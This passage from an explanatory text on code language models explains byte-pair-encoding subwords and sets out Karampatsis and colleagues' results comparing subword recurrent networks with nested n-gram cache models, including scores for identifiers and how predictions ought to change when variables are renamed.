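Karampatsis removed the LSTM's main weakness by splitting names into subwords, short strings of characters that the network predicts one after another. Byte-pair encoding selects the subwords. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of code, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this several thousand times. Common tokens such as `public` end up as one unit, while rare names remain in several pieces. Since all the individual characters stay in the vocabulary, the network can produce any name.

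The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a network gives `row` a probability of 1/16 and then gives `Idx` and an end-of-name mark a combined probability of 1/4, the whole name has a probability of 1/64, which corresponds to 6 bits. The total number of bits per full token can be compared with an n-gram model's score if both models can predict every name.

In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020) measured how splitting tokens into smaller units affects vocabulary. Their full Java collection had 11.6 million distinct tokens but lacked 42% of the distinct tokens in the test code. Splitting names at capital letters and underscores reduced the vocabulary to about 1.3 million and the missing share to 8%. Byte-pair encoding with 10,000 merges reduced the vocabulary to about 10,000 units and the missing share to zero. However,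 it made the sequence about 37% longer, so the network had to carry information across more steps.

Subwords also change how a model can relate similar names. An ordinary word-level model treats `rowIdx` and `colIdx` as unrelated labels, but a subword model may represent both with the piece `Idx`, so what it learns from one can affect the other. This is partly exact matching on smaller units, so an improvement from subwords is not due only to learned similarity.

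Splitting tokens into smaller units with byte-pair encoding may help the network learn. Karampatsis and colleagues cite evidence that the vectors of rare words stay close to their random starting values because training seldom updates them. Before splitting, 83% of the Java tokens occurred ten times or fewer, whereas more than 97% of the units produced by splitting occurred over 1,000 times.

### The contest reversed

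Both papers used a single-layer gated recurrent network (GRU). They tested it on the same Java projects as Hellendoorn and Devanbu, with the same 16 million training tokens and then with 1.44 billion. To adapt to a new project, the network took one training step on each stretch of code after predicting it. For the maintenance setting, it trained this way on the project's other files. The table gives the 2020 paper's results in bits per full token.

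| Model | Training tokens | Static | Dynamic | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram | 16 million | 6.25 | 5.54 | 5.30 |
| Nested cache | 16 million | – | 2.57 | 2.23 |
| Network with whole tokens | 16 million | 4.30 | 3.07 | – |
| Subword network, 512 hidden numbers | 16 million | 4.77 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| Subword network, 2,048 hidden numbers | 16 million | 4.77 | 2.08 | – |
| Nested cache | 1.44 billion | – | 2.49 | 2.17 |
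| Subword network, 512 hidden numbers | 1.44 billion | 3.15 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Subword network, 2,048 hidden numbers | 1.44 billion | 2.40 | 1.23 | – |

With 16 million training tokens, the smaller subword network beat the nested cache model by only 0.03 bits in the dynamic setting. With 5,000 merges instead of 10,000, its lead was 0.30 bits, so the result depended on the choice of subwords. In the static setting, the network with whole tokens had lower cross-entropy than the subword network, so subwords alone were not an improvement. The subword network gained more from adapting, probably because it could learn the spelling and use of a project's new names.

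The larger training set made a much clearer difference. With about 90 times as much code from other projects, the nested cache model improved by 0.08 bits in the dynamic setting, while the smaller subword network improved by 0.82. Hellendoorn and Devanbu had found a similarly small gain of 0.06 bits for their nested model. Both models had the same access to earlier test files, so the network must have learned something from the other projects that the nested model could not. It may have learned which contexts are alike, how programmers build names, or how to use tokens more than five places back, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

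The reversal was less complete in other languages. The right-hand columns of the next table give the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct token's position in a model's list of suggestions. It is 1 if the correct token is always first and 0.5 if it is always second. All results are for the dynamic setting and the full training sets.

| Language | Bits, nested cache | Bits, larger subword network | Rank score, nested cache | Rank score, larger subword network |
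|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.750 | 0.824 |
| C | 1.67 | 1.36 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| Python | 1.45 | 1.90 | 0.712 | 0.876 |

In C, the nested cache model ranked the right token slightly higher on average. Karampatsis and colleagues saw signs of considerable duplication in the C collection, which would favour exact counts. In Python, the nested cache model had the lower cross-entropy but a much worse rank score. More training data halved its Python cross-entropy from 2.89 bits but raised its rank score only from 0.660 to 0.712. The two measures disagree so much that the Python result is hard to interpret.

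Because it stores counts, the n-gram model trained on the full collections also needed 50 to 60 gigabytes of working memory, while the networks needed less than half a gigabyte to suggest code.

### Names and everything else

Karampatsis and colleagues also scored identifiers separately, and their results for Java in the dynamic setting help to show where the network's advantage lay.

| Model | Training tokens | Right identifier ranked first | Rank score, identifiers | Rank score, all tokens |
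|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cache | 16 million | 49.9% | 0.568 | 0.746 |
| Subword network, 512 | 16 million | 45.5% | 0.527 | 0.770 |
| The same with a cache | 16 million | 50.5% | 0.563 | 0.774 |
| Nested cache | 1.44 billion | 52.2% | 0.591 | 0.750 |
| Subword network, 2,048 | 1.44 billion | 57.5% | 0.629 | 0.824 |
| The same with a cache | 1.44 billion | 60.7% | 0.655 | 0.833 |

With 16 million training tokens, the subword network was worse than the nested cache model on identifiers but better over all tokens. Its overall advantage must therefore have come from other tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. In the loop example, these include the brace after the header but not the index after `a[`, which is an identifier.

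The network's cache stores each identifier in the test code with the five tokens before it. When the same five tokens occur again, the cache retrieves the identifiers that followed them, and the network scores them. This raised the accuracy of the network's first choice of identifier by 5 percentage points. The network had already read those identifiers and trained on earlier files, but exact matching supplied names that the network had failed to retain or retrieve.

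The largest network, a one-layer recurrent network trained on far more code, beat the nested cache model on identifiers even without a cache. Adding a cache still raised its top-1 accuracy by 3 percentage points. Transformers can use attention to copy names from earlier text, so current code models may not need a separate cache.

### What renaming should change

All these comparisons used code with the names its programmers had chosen, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a prediction changes when the names alone change, as in the loop example.

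Let r be a renaming that turns `i` into `j` and `N` into `M` throughout a piece of code. If names were arbitrary labels, an ideal model would satisfy

P(r(v) | r(c)) = P(v | c)

for every context c and next token v. The brace is not a name, so its prediction should survive the renaming unchanged. The prediction of the index should follow the new name. If `i` has a probability of 0.8 after `a[` in the `i` loop, `j` should have a probability of 0.8 in the `j` loop.

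The models in this section would respond differently to a renaming. A network with an unknown token treats all names outside its vocabulary as identical, so replacing one with another changes neither its input nor its prediction of the brace. But the network cannot predict the new name, because the most specific prediction it can make is "unknown". Hellendoorn and Devanbu's scores with and without credit for that prediction show how much this matters. A test that covered only brackets and keywords would miss this failure.

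When a programmer renames a variable throughout a file, the counts from that file transfer exactly to the new name, provided that the file did not already use it. If `i` followed `a[` in four cases out of five before the renaming, `rowIdx` does so afterwards. Counts from other files do not change. In the earlier example of nested counts, `i` had a probability of 0.6. If the programmer renames it to `rowIdx` only in the current file, and no other file uses that name, the new name gets (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The old name still gets 0.2 from the other files, although it no longer exists in this one.

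A subword network is not guaranteed either to generalise or to fail when one variable name replaces another. It can process and generate both names, but it has to learn that they play the same role. The shared subword `Idx` might make a change from `rowIdx` to `colIdx` easier to handle than a change from `rowIdx` to `p`.

Real names carry information about the code, so even a very good model should not satisfy the equation exactly. Programmers usually call counters `i` and `j`, and a name like `customer` in the same loop header would suggest unusual code. Accuracy could therefore fall after renaming because the model has lost useful information, even if it still recognises the loop. A model also has more chances to make an error when spelling a name with four pieces than a name with one. Swapping names that are about equally common, equally long and conventional in the same role would reduce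 both problems.

A single average could also hide a model's failure to follow the new name. If a renaming adds 3 bits to the loss on one token in 20 and leaves the rest unchanged, average cross-entropy rises by only 0.15 bits per token. Names and other tokens need separate scores, as in Karampatsis and colleagues' results for identifiers.

Even if the network made similar predictions for two loops, their context vectors might not be close. A direct test would measure the distance between the vectors after the closing bracket and again after `a[`, and compare both with the distances between unrelated contexts. It would repeat the measurements in an untrained network to find how much of the closeness comes from the shared ending alone. If the trained network has learned that the loops are alike, their vectors should be closer at the bracket, relative to unrelated contexts, than in the untrained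 network. They should be further apart after `a[`, where the two predictions have to differ.
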